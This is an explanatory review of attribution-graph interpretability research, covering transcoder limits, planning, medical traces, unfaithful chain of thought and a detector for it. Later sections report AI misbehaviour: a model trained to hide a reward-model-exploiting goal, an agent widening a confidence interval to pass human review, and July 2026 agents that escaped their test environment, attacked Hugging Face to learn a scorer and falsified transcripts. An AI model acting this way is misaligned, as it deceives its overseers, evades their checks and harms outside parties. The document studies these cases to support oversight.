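Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what triggered the model's response to one deliberately garbled request, because almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes. A transcoder learns its features from typical text and has too few to cover every concept the model might represent, so it reconstructs the model's activity poorly on strange input.

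The graph still ends in the right token, so readers have to check how much of the influence starts at error nodes. This is a limit of the tool, and larger transcoders or more varied training data should reduce it. The problem may persist in practice, because the strange outputs that people want explained often come from strange inputs.

It is harder to explain why a model did not do something. When a model complied with a request it should have refused, the graph showed how it produced the text but not why it didn't refuse. The graph leaves out inactive features, any of which might have changed the output had it not been suppressed.

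Comparing two similar prompts can expose such features, as it did for Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan, and Ameisen and colleagues expect many future analyses to rely on it. They also propose switching off active features one at a time and looking for inactive ones that then turn on. This would work with the invented numbers for the Karpathy prompt, where removing the suppression of 1.5 raises the input to "can't answer" from 0.5 to 2.0, above the threshold of 1.0.

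But the search could fail for Jordan. Suppose that known-entity and known-answer features each contribute half of the 3.0 suppression of "can't answer". Removing either group raises the input only from −1.0 to 0.5, so "can't answer" stays off and the search doesn't find it. Looking for features that tend to be active together across many prompts wouldn't help either, because a feature is rarely active at the same time as one that reliably suppresses it.

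Finding suppressed features is a problem for the tool, but the need to say which response is missing comes from the question itself.

### Features at the wrong level of generality

The twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" shared no feature. Ameisen and colleagues give this as an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder divides one concept among many narrower features. Each narrower feature may represent something real, such as a particular kind of context in which "during" is likely, but not the step the researcher has in mind.

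A related problem, feature absorption, causes a general feature to stay inactive on some examples it should cover. A transcoder might have a feature for US cities that is inactive on New York and Los Angeles because more specific features represent those two instead. A researcher who relied on the general feature could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat New York as a US city.

Larger transcoders tend to make splitting worse because their features are less general. Smaller ones have broader features but capture less of the model's computation, so a researcher can't fix both problems by changing the size. Supernodes help with individual graphs, but the model may use the same mechanism on two prompts through different features, which makes the two graphs look unrelated. Some researchers are trying transcoder-like tools that include both broad and narrow features.

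Some concepts are less scattered. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* compared graphs for the same concept across 100 prompts. The graphs differed in their peripheral features but shared a core set that appeared more often than randomly chosen features. This core was most stable for toxicity and sentiment, where a few features tied to particular words recurred, and weaker for reasoning. This suggests that place names and numbers were good subjects for explanation, since they are also closely tied to particular words.

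Some features may be missing because of how researchers train the transcoder. The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* argues that the penalty on active features leads cross-layer transcoders to miss features in the middle layers. A likely reason is that one early feature can write directly to many later layers, which adds less to the penalty than a chain of features passing the information along. If this is right, the tool may leave out intermediate steps that an explanation needs. The set of case studies supporting the claim was still incomplete.

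### The search for plans outside rhyme

The clearest examples of planning come from rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, looked for others among the 2.5 million features of a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. Code and recipes seemed good candidates because a function that has to return a list limits the code leading up to it, and the name of a dish limits its ingredients, much as a rhyme limits a line.

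The search compared the outputs each feature promotes with lists of programming and cooking words. It found 1,883 apparent matches for code and 628 for cooking, and Jacopin rejected them all. The features for "long" also promoted Russian and Portuguese words for long, so they concerned length, not the programming type. Features for "for" promoted translations of the preposition. A feature for "stock" also promoted "market", so it had little to do with cooking.

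Jacopin concludes only that the method can't currently locate plans in these subjects, which leaves open whether the model plans in them. Even this conclusion depends on how the search worked, because it looked for features that promote particular words and could miss a more abstract feature, such as one for code that is about to return a list.

The contrast with rhyme is also less sharp than it seems. To find rhyme features, Jacopin took features for single words and sorted them with a pronouncing dictionary, which grouped "found", "round", "around" and "ground" together. The features for "ground" counted as rhyme features in that search, but as false matches in the recipe search because they didn't specifically mean ground meat. Rhyme doesn't depend on a word's meaning, so an ordinary word feature is enough for studying it, while studying a plan for a recipe may require a feature for one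 particular meaning.

The success of Jacopin's rhyme interventions depended heavily on having suitable features. In 136 attempts to replace one rhyme with a word from another group, the new word's probability stayed below one in a million 98 times and reached at least 10% only nine times. All nine used groups whose features were most specific to particular words.

Jacopin first presented these results as a replication of the planning site in Haiku, but a correction in July 2026 narrowed the claim. The interventions had no effect at the newline and worked best at the last token of the prompt. This isn't planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because the new word comes immediately after that token.

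*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a different search and found a possible plan in ordinary prose. A language model picked out promising graphs from Wikipedia sentences. One sentence begins "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma-2-2B continues it with "Fork". Many of the active features concern rivers and streams, although the sentence hasn't mentioned water. When Gemma-2-2B wrote more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River".

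The paper suggests that the river features reflect planning. They could instead just help predict the next word, since "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river. To show that the model was planning, researchers would have to alter the river features before "Fork" and find that this changed both the later word "River" and the text leading up to it.

### Known answers and natural substitutes

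The highway sentence is also hard to test because it has no right answer. It doesn't name the city, so the road could follow the North Fork of many rivers, or the North Shore of a lake. A researcher could replace the river features with lake features, but it is unclear exactly what the model should then write. In the Texas and California example, the expected output was a single word.

Another graph from the same search shows that an output is much easier to explain when the possible answers form a closed set. The prompt was "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", and Gemma continued with "Animated". All the most likely continuations were award categories, and each had its own group of features. A researcher could suppress one group, strengthen another and predict which category the model would name.

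Addition was especially easy to explain because Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on every two-digit sum and had a short list of ways a model might add.

Researchers don't need to have the right hypothesis in advance. In the banana case, they found no clear support for their first guess about the mechanism, and tracing the attention heads suggested a better one. But they could easily test the new idea because the question allowed only two answers and changing "yellow" to "red" was an obvious way to switch between them. Better tools could suggest hypotheses for open-ended text too, but they couldn't supply a right answer where none exists, so this last condition depends mainly on the output.

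## Attempts to explain diagnoses, false reasoning and hidden goals

Few people need to know why a model wrote "Austin". They are more likely to want an explanation when they have to act on a model's advice or rely on a long chain of its reasoning, or when an AI agent (a model that can run commands and take actions by itself) has done something harmful or deceptive.

Regulators have begun to ask developers to explain harmful acts by agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a report on the "chain of events" behind an incident and a "root cause analysis". The EU had not described how to do such an analysis or what information to use. Public incident databases are of limited use because developers contribute to them voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's written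 reasoning.

The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, rates agents' misconduct on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of its test environment. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying or erasing evidence. Both ratings depend partly on what the agent knew or was trying to do, which may not be clear from a list of its actions.

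Outputs like these meet few of the conditions that made "Austin" easy to explain. The closest attempts to explain them with attribution graphs use simplified versions of such outputs.

### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. Haiku had to name the one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that the prompt doesn't mention.

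The attribution graph has much the same structure as the one for Dallas. Features for the patient's condition activate features for preeclampsia, which activate features for symptoms that would confirm it. Pregnancy contributes most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. The graph also contains features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for other symptoms of preeclampsia switched off. Haiku's most likely answer became a question about decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disorders. This is better evidence than if the original answer had only disappeared, because the new question fits the other diagnosis in the graph.

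This experiment is weaker evidence than the swap from Texas to California, because the researchers removed one diagnosis without inserting another, and many illnesses reduce appetite. They could test the account further by inhibiting the gallbladder features as well and checking whether the question about appetite also disappears.

After its answer, Haiku wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. From the text alone, a reader can't tell whether that diagnosis led to the question or was a justification Haiku produced afterwards. In the trace, the preeclampsia features were active before Haiku answered, and inhibiting them changed the answer, so the diagnosis probably did lead to the question.

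### Whether the model weighed two diagnoses

Other medical prompts gave less tidy graphs. For a woman with a sudden, severe headache, Haiku suggested asking about neck stiffness. Features for bleeding around the brain supported this answer, as a doctor might expect. Features for meningitis were also active, although it was not a likely diagnosis.

The hardest case was a 45-year-old man with fatigue, mild shortness of breath and slightly swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contains features for heart failure, which get input from the swollen ankles and the shortness of breath. It also contains features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), but these get only weak input from the listed symptoms, so it is unclear why they were active.

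Asking about chest pain is useful because severe, sudden pain is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. A doctor might ask about it for that reason. But a model could produce the same question by adding up associations, with each diagnosis promoting the symptoms that often accompany it. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared the two diagnoses.

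An example with invented probabilities shows why the answer doesn't reveal whether the model is adding associations or trying to tell the diagnoses apart. The first method would favour the symptom with the highest sum, and the second would favour the one with the largest difference.

| Symptom | Probability with acute coronary syndrome | Probability with heart failure | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
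| Chest pain | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Cough | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both methods choose chest pain. A symptom with a probability of 0.7 under each diagnosis would have a higher sum, 1.4, but a difference of zero. Researchers could learn more from a prompt with such a symptom available, because the two methods would then lead to different questions.

Haiku also wrote that chest pain could indicate a life-threatening condition, but the researchers could not tell whether this had influenced its choice. They describe all these cases as simple, with textbook symptoms. Haiku seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some less medically sound than others. The researchers warn that the results don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

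### Real and invented working

A model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, as Haiku's description of carrying the 1 did. (This is separate from mechanistic faithfulness.)

Lindsey and colleagues traced one faithful chain of thought and two unfaithful ones. In the faithful case, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, and the graph shows that it did this using the square root of 64. In the unfaithful cases, it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly.

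In one of the cosine cases, Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that Haiku was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making a claim without regard for whether it is true.

The researchers couldn't rule out that the graph had missed a calculation. Haiku might also have made an informed guess, because cosines of random angles tend to be close to 1 or −1. About 41% of angles have a cosine above 0.8 or below −0.8, compared with 20% if all values between −1 and 1 were equally likely.

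In the other cosine case, the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The problem required Haiku to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine $x$ that leads to the user's answer $h$ must satisfy

$$x = \frac{h}{5} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, a value it had reached by working backwards from the user's answer of 4. In the graph, features for the 4 and for the multiplication by 5 lead to a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which promotes the digit 8.

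With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to the 0.8 that Haiku gave. Someone who checked that figure with a calculator might have concluded that Haiku had computed it.

In the first of two tests of the account, the researchers inhibited each group of features, which weakened the groups that followed it in the graph. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8.

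They then varied the user's suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. On the square root problem, Haiku always computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing.

This second test doesn't require access to the model's internals. It shows that the answer depends on the hint, but not where the hint enters the working. For example, Haiku could have written an arbitrary cosine and then got the multiplication wrong to reach 4. The graph and the inhibition experiments show that the hint had already influenced the cosine.

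The example is still very different from an ordinary audit. Lindsey and colleagues chose an artificial problem and had a clear guess about what they would find, but an auditor often wouldn't know which part of a long argument to suspect.

They also couldn't explain why Haiku used the hint at all. They suggested that features related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) might be involved, but their graphs took the attention patterns as given. The account explains why Haiku wrote 0.8 and not some other number, but not why it worked backwards instead of admitting that it couldn't compute the cosine.

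### A detector of unfaithful reasoning

Tracing one digit by hand took a team of specialists. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of this tracing for whole chains of thought written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The detector first picks out a few important tokens in each sentence, which are those the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change the sentence or what followed. It then traces a small attribution graph for each sentence and compresses it into a vector. It gets a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's internal states at layer 15 as the model processes the text.

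This gives two descriptions of the whole argument. The first has a vector $x_i$ for every sentence $i$ and a number $a_{ij}$ for the strength of the link between sentences $i$ and $j$. The second has corresponding vectors $y_k$ and links $b_{kl}$. The detector measures the distance between them as

$$\min_{\pi}\Big[(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,k}\pi_{ik}\,\lVert x_i-y_k\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_{i,j,k,l}\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}\,(a_{ij}-b_{kl})^2\Big]$$

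The weights $\pi_{ik}$ set how strongly sentence $i$ in one description is matched with sentence $k$ in the other, and taking the minimum gives the best matching. The first term in the brackets compares the content of the sentences, the second compares the links between them, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Shen and colleagues trained the system to give faithful reasoning a small distance and unfaithful reasoning a large one. The trained system flags any argument whose distance exceeds a threshold.

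They compared its accuracy with that of several other methods, including a language model that judged the reasoning from its text:

| Subject | Circuit-based detector | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69% | 53% |
| Common misconceptions | 78% | 61% |
| Algebra | 77% | 74% |
| Biomedicine | 78% | 70% |

Another table in the paper swaps the detector's figures for algebra and biomedicine. An earlier circuit-based method traced every token and ran out of memory on the logic and biomedicine questions. The new detector traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens.

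These results are an improvement, but a detector that is wrong about a quarter of the time can't settle whether a particular chain of thought is faithful. The detector also transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects.

A more basic problem is that the benchmark's labels may not always match what the model did. People labelled each chain of thought by its text, not the computation behind it, using signs such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance. In the cosine case, Haiku's 0.8 could have looked reasonable to such a reader. High accuracy on this benchmark therefore means only that the detector agrees with human judgements.

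The output is also a score rather than an explanation. However, Shen and colleagues found that reasoning written to justify a predetermined answer tends to differ in content between the two descriptions, while reasoning with broken connections tends to differ in its links. This could help an investigator decide what to examine, but they would still have to trace how the model reached its answer.

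### A model trained to please a flawed judge

Hidden goals are harder to study because researchers rarely know whether a model has one. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by using a model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately given a hidden goal.

The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Marks and colleagues trained the model on documents about a fictional study, which listed biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to exploit some of these biases but not others. The model began to exploit the others too, which suggests it had learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models. Training also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal the strategy when asked.

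Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model. They used ordinary training text and the fictional documents, but no conversations and no examples of the unwanted behaviour. One feature was active almost only on text about the fictional study or the quirks it described.

This feature was active on all 100 short questions and statements, whatever their subject, when each was presented as a user's message to an assistant. Without the conversation format, it was active on only one of them, a request for a poem about Paris. Poems were the subject of one of the quirks. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

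A feature that is always active could still have no effect on the output, so the researchers inhibited the whole group and tested several behaviours. In one, the model was asked for a one-line poem and often added a second, unrequested poem about the first. In another, it listed law schools and then abruptly advised the user to vote, or to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime.

| Behaviour | Did training reward it directly? | Before inhibition | After inhibition |
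|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an unrequested poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advises calling 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advises voting | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Names the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

This is good evidence that the features contributed to the behaviour. The poem result matters most for the claim about a hidden goal, because the model had never been trained to add such poems, so learning each quirk as a separate habit wouldn't explain them.

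The features are active both in the conversation where the model added a poem and in the one where it mentioned 9-1-1, so they don't explain the difference by themselves. In the graphs, they combine with features for the subject under discussion, such as poetry or law, to activate features for adding something to a finished answer.

In the chocolate example, by contrast, the features for the quirks promote "chocolate" only weakly. Most of its support comes from features that are active on recipes in general, such as those for herbs, and that promote it directly. Training seems to have given the model a specific habit of recommending chocolate in addition to the general strategy. The quirk features still affected the result, since pushing them below zero was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

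This complicates the idea of removing a hidden goal by suppressing its features, because some of the behaviour that the goal produced in training may have become independent of it. Direct training doesn't fully explain which behaviours persisted under inhibition, though, since the advice to vote was also trained directly and disappeared completely.

The researchers also knew what the goal was and had fictional documents that described it in plain words, advantages that auditors usually lack. Features active on those documents are easy to label. If a model developed a goal by itself, there might be no such documents, and the features related to it could be much harder to recognise.

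### Deceptive acts reported in system cards

Developers have also looked for internal signs of misconduct that nobody deliberately trained into a model. They report some of this work in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks.

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which summarises a METR report, describes a case from an Anthropic system card. An agent cheated on a task and widened a confidence interval (the range given for an uncertain result) to make its solution "look plausible". Its reasoning mentioned human review. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) reports active features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "cleanup to avoid detection", apparently in connection with this kind of behaviour.

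These accounts are second-hand, so the details are uncertain. If they are accurate, the features suggest that the agent represented what it was doing as deception and did not just make a statistical error. But the labels may be too strong, as "known answer" may have been, and a model might represent deception without acting on it. A stronger test would be to suppress the features at the point where the agent chose the interval and see whether it then reported an honest one.

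### How investigators explained the July 2026 attack

Explanations of the most serious case of misconduct by agents so far rely mostly on what the agents wrote and did. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks in an environment meant to isolate them. Agents found a way to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

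For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their final analysis relied on more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and chain of thought.

The investigators concluded that the attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon found another way to produce the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would check their methods and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were wrong about the check, and could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

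This explanation is easy to understand. It is also contrastive, because it gives a reason why the agents carried on hacking instead of handing in their answers. It fits what the agents wrote, too. One noted that the attack was out of scope and then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Its weakness is that it relies heavily on chains of thought, which can misrepresent how a model reached an output, as the cosine example shows. The evidence is strongest where an agent wrote down a plan and then carried it out, because the action supports the text. It is weaker where the investigators infer something from what the agents didn't write. For example, the investigators found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans, but an agent might try to avoid detection without writing about it.

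The transcripts were also imperfect records, because agents had experimented with falsifying them to show a different command from the one they ran. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the successful falsifications it found were small tests that were easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out others.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had given a misleading account. An AI classified 97 of 100 attacking agents as having shown interest in the scorer when they joined the attack, but nobody had time to check the labels in detail.

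OpenAI's own technical report also draws on chains of thought, actions and outputs, but extends the review to past training runs. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved despite many attempts. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, which supports the claim that impossible tasks drove the behaviour.

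OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training by exploiting their environment, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. In a later test, models became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in some cases when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This intervention changed the models' surroundings rather than their internal features, so it helps explain when agents attack but doesn't identify the internal steps that lead to an attack.

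An attribution graph might answer the narrower question of whether other agents' behaviour influenced the agent that wrote "We should continue". Researchers could trace the word "continue" and suppress the features for other agents' behaviour. If this made no difference to the decision, the remark about peers would look more like a justification than a reason.

The METR investigators couldn't have run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Their agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR has called for broader investigations that would address this, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

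## Whether success on these outputs extends to others

Nobody appears to have traced an agent's decision to join an attack in the way that researchers traced "Austin". The case for expecting someone to manage it has roughly this form:

1. Researchers have explained some outputs.
2. Other outputs resemble these in the ways that matter.
3. Only a shortage of good tools and skilled labour stands in the way of explaining them.
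4. So researchers can explain other outputs too.

The four best-known cases support the opening premise if "explained" means a partial causal explanation. The conclusion is vague because "other outputs" could mean a few more or nearly all of them, and the argument is much stronger if it means a few more.

### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to determine precisely, and they don't report how many prompts they tried or what counted as satisfying. They describe the published cases as "existence proofs" and as a sample biased by what their tools can detect.

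The Dallas trace is an existence proof that a model can use an unstated intermediate step and that researchers can find it. However carefully the researchers picked the example, it refutes the claim that nobody can ever follow a language model's computation. But it doesn't show how often a model works this way or how often a trace would succeed.

A success rate says more, but only about prompts like the ones in the sample. Suppose that prompts are either easy or hard to trace, that a share $p$ of them are easy, and that tracing succeeds at rates $s_e$ and $s_h$. The overall rate is

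$$s = p\,s_e + (1-p)\,s_h$$

With invented rates of 55% for easy prompts and 5% for hard ones:

| Prompts | Share that are easy | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those the researchers tried | 40% | 25% |
| Those that users send | 10% | 10% |

The tool is equally good in both rows. Trying ten times as many prompts of the same kind would make the 25% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 10%. The researchers presumably tried prompts they hoped would work, so the rate for ordinary use is probably below 25%, but finding out how far below would require sampling the prompts users send.

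The published cases were also selected for success, since they come from the quarter of attempts that succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues limited this bias by trying to run their intervention experiments only after choosing which cases to study, so they didn't simply publish the cases where the interventions worked.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives a rough idea of what happens with less carefully chosen text. It started with 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, each cut off in mid-sentence at a point where Gemma-2-2B predicted the next word correctly. It excluded function words such as "the" and words that the model was nearly certain of. Software labelled the attribution graph for each passage, and a language model rated how interesting the graphs were. People then read the ten most promising and found two interesting, the ones about the North Fork and the Academy Award.

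Two in 1,000 can't be compared with one in four as a success rate, because nobody read the other 990 graphs and a graph can be clear without being interesting. For example, one passage ends "Recent warming is discussed in terms of global", and most readers can see why Gemma continued with "warming" without a graph. The rating instructions also used mechanisms from the Haiku study, such as hidden intermediate steps and parallel routes, as examples of what to look for. This made the search more likely to find mechanisms similar to the known ones than new ones.

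### Whether other models behave alike

Several groups have repeated parts of the original work. Anthropic reports that the team behind its open tools has used them to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual behaviour in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a replication on a simple mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues wrote a joint review with researchers from five organisations, aiming to produce "replications and extensions" of the method.

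Lin (2025) announced that review in August 2025 in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Four teams had divided the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder on several models. Lin also repeated the Dallas experiment on Neuronpedia. Suppressing the "capital" step made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" step made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature made it answer "Sacramento".

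Llama 3.1 8B also answered "Texas" when Arora and colleagues switched off a group of neurons for capital cities. The two experiments used different models and different units of analysis. Both models apparently answer with the unstated state when they no longer represent the request for its capital, as one would expect if the state is a real step on the way to the answer.

The other cases have travelled less well:

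| Mechanism reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku | What later work found in other models |
|---|---|
| An unstated state leads to its capital | Much the same in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| A rhyme word planned at the newline shapes the line | A newline state that controls the rhyme in two Gemma models, little or no such effect in most others |
| A sum comes from several partial calculations | Overlapping partial rules in several open models, with different details |
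| A familiar name suppresses a default refusal | Familiarity controls refusal in some Gemma models, but ten open models lean towards answering |

An account of Haiku might not describe another model. Lindsey and colleagues list how universal the mechanisms are among their unanswered questions.

But the argument depends on other models being just as open to explanation, not on their working the same way. The mechanism failed to replicate in Qwen-3, but Hanna and Ameisen used the method to find a different one, in which the model mostly retrieves its rhymes late, and they supported that account with their own interventions.

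How similar the kinds of output are matters more, but there is less evidence about this. Lindsey and colleagues found some structure common to most of their graphs, in which paths run from features for particular words, through more abstract features, to features that promote particular outputs. They also found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt. This suggests that Haiku doesn't handle each prompt in a wholly different way, but the observations come from the prompts they chose to study. The computation behind a long argument or an agent's decision may well contain the same kinds of parts and still fail several of the conditions that made the short cases tractable.

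Larger models could be easier or harder to explain. Haiku represented concepts independently of language more often than a smaller model did, so a larger model may have features that are more general and easier to label. But Lindsey and colleagues expect the mechanisms of more capable models to be harder to guess in advance. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides tools for testing this on somewhat larger open models. It includes transcoders and sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with versions that span several layers.

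### The cost in labour

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes, and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Follow-up experiments take longer. Spending an hour or two on one important token is reasonable, but at that rate a reply of 100 tokens would take 100 to 200 hours, plus the time needed to work out how the graphs fit together.

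Most of that time is spent deciding what the features mean and which ones belong together. Three projects have tried to automate this step.

Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting, first published in November 2025, tests each feature on four or five extra prompts, written by a language model to keep the pattern of the original prompt but change its content. The software records where each feature is most active, and fixed rules then assign the feature a role and a name.

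The extra prompts helped identify one feature that was weakly active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt and could have passed for a feature that detects "is". On the extra prompts, it was most active on whichever small word came just before "capital", at up to 17 times its strength on the Dallas prompt, so the software labelled it as a feature for saying "capital".

Birardi and Paulo automatically sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph on Gemma-2-2B into eight groups. A published human annotation of the same prompt has 21 features in five groups. To compare the two groupings, Birardi and Paulo used each to try to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about each of the other 49 states. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. It worked for at most six states with features chosen by influence alone, and for none with random features.

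The automatic groups also accounted for more of the output than the manual ones, with a completeness score of 0.83 against 0.70. Part of that advantage comes from their size, because every feature in a group counts toward the score. The swaps are better evidence that the software grouped features about as well as a person did.

*ADAG*, which appeared in April 2026, analyzes neurons without using the texts on which they are usually active. For each neuron, it calculates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It groups neurons for which both sets of numbers are similar. One language model then describes each group, and another predicts the numbers from the description. A description gets a high score if the predictions correlate well with the real values.

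Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had already put together by hand:

| What the description has to predict | Expert's score | Software's score |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Which next tokens the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the software because it wrote 20 descriptions of each group and kept the highest-scoring one. Even so, the expert and the software tied on the inputs, so the expert's time produced no measurable benefit there.

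The most recent of the three, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, is the simplest. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes, sorts the descriptions into groups, and tidies the groups. This costs about 3 to 6 cents for a graph with about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one with about 585. At those prices, labelling 100 graphs for a 100-token reply would cost between $3 and $61.

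### From one case to a hundred

When labelling takes little effort, researchers can check whether a finding from one trace holds across many prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* ran its software on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The software found a group of features for the unstated state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, people found suitable features that the software had missed, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none.

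For this family of prompts, an existence proof has become a rate. Nobody can say any longer that Dallas was a lucky choice.

The software's labels warrant some caution, because GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the model's likely answers when it sorts the features. It can already link Dallas to Texas, and it is instructed to preserve intermediate reasoning steps, so it might apply the label "Texas" too readily. The interventions make this less worrying, because setting the group to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made that answer more likely, including on prompts that the model had originally got wrong.

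Neurons gave poorer results than transcoder features on the same prompts. The software grouped only 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of the features. For the question about the state containing Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. The amount that automation can explain therefore still depends on which units it starts from.

### Whether automation reaches harder outputs

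All three projects used capitals, which are the easiest case. Addition requires more precise labels. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also tested about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers, which produced 1,885 groups. About 65% of the groups had labels for something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% had labels related to writing a number. Only 12 groups, less than 1%, had labels for a step in the arithmetic.

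The same groups scored well on the usual tests. Given a description of a group and ten features, a language model picked out the one that belonged to the group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. These tests measure whether a group is coherent, and a group of features for the plus sign is coherent but doesn't help anyone understand how the model adds.

The comparison with Haiku is slightly unfair to the software, because in the two sums that the paper illustrates, Gemma's next token is only the first digit of the answer. Writing "5" after "114+405=" requires some estimate of the sum's size but hardly requires a last-digit route. No group in those two graphs had a label for estimating the sum's size.

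The likely cause is the five text examples behind each description. Text examples also misled Ameisen and colleagues about arithmetic features until they made operand plots. Software could make such plots easily, but somebody first has to realise that addition needs them. It isn't clear what the corresponding plot would be for a plan or a deception.

The swaps in Birardi and Paulo's method worked about as well for authors as for capitals, but much less often for company founders and painters. The researchers can't tell whether the labels, the graphs or the transcoder caused the difference. The method's rules also didn't fully transfer to French.

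Arora and colleagues provide the best evidence that automation can widen the range of outputs. They studied a short prompt, found by an earlier automated search, that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice. The earlier work had produced 150 variants of the prompt, which led to harmful replies between 0% and 88.5% of the time. Arora and colleagues traced the point just before the reply on each variant and sorted the neurons into 20 groups.

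On the original prompt, 28% of replies were harmful. One group seemed to steer the model towards caution, and switching it off raised the figure to 88%, though more replies were also incoherent. A second group responded to the wording of the request, and switching it off lowered the figure to 12%. Both results fit the unaltered model's behaviour across variants of the prompt. Variants on which the caution group contributed more tended to have fewer harmful replies (a correlation of −0.70), while those on which the wording group contributed more tended to have more (0.71).

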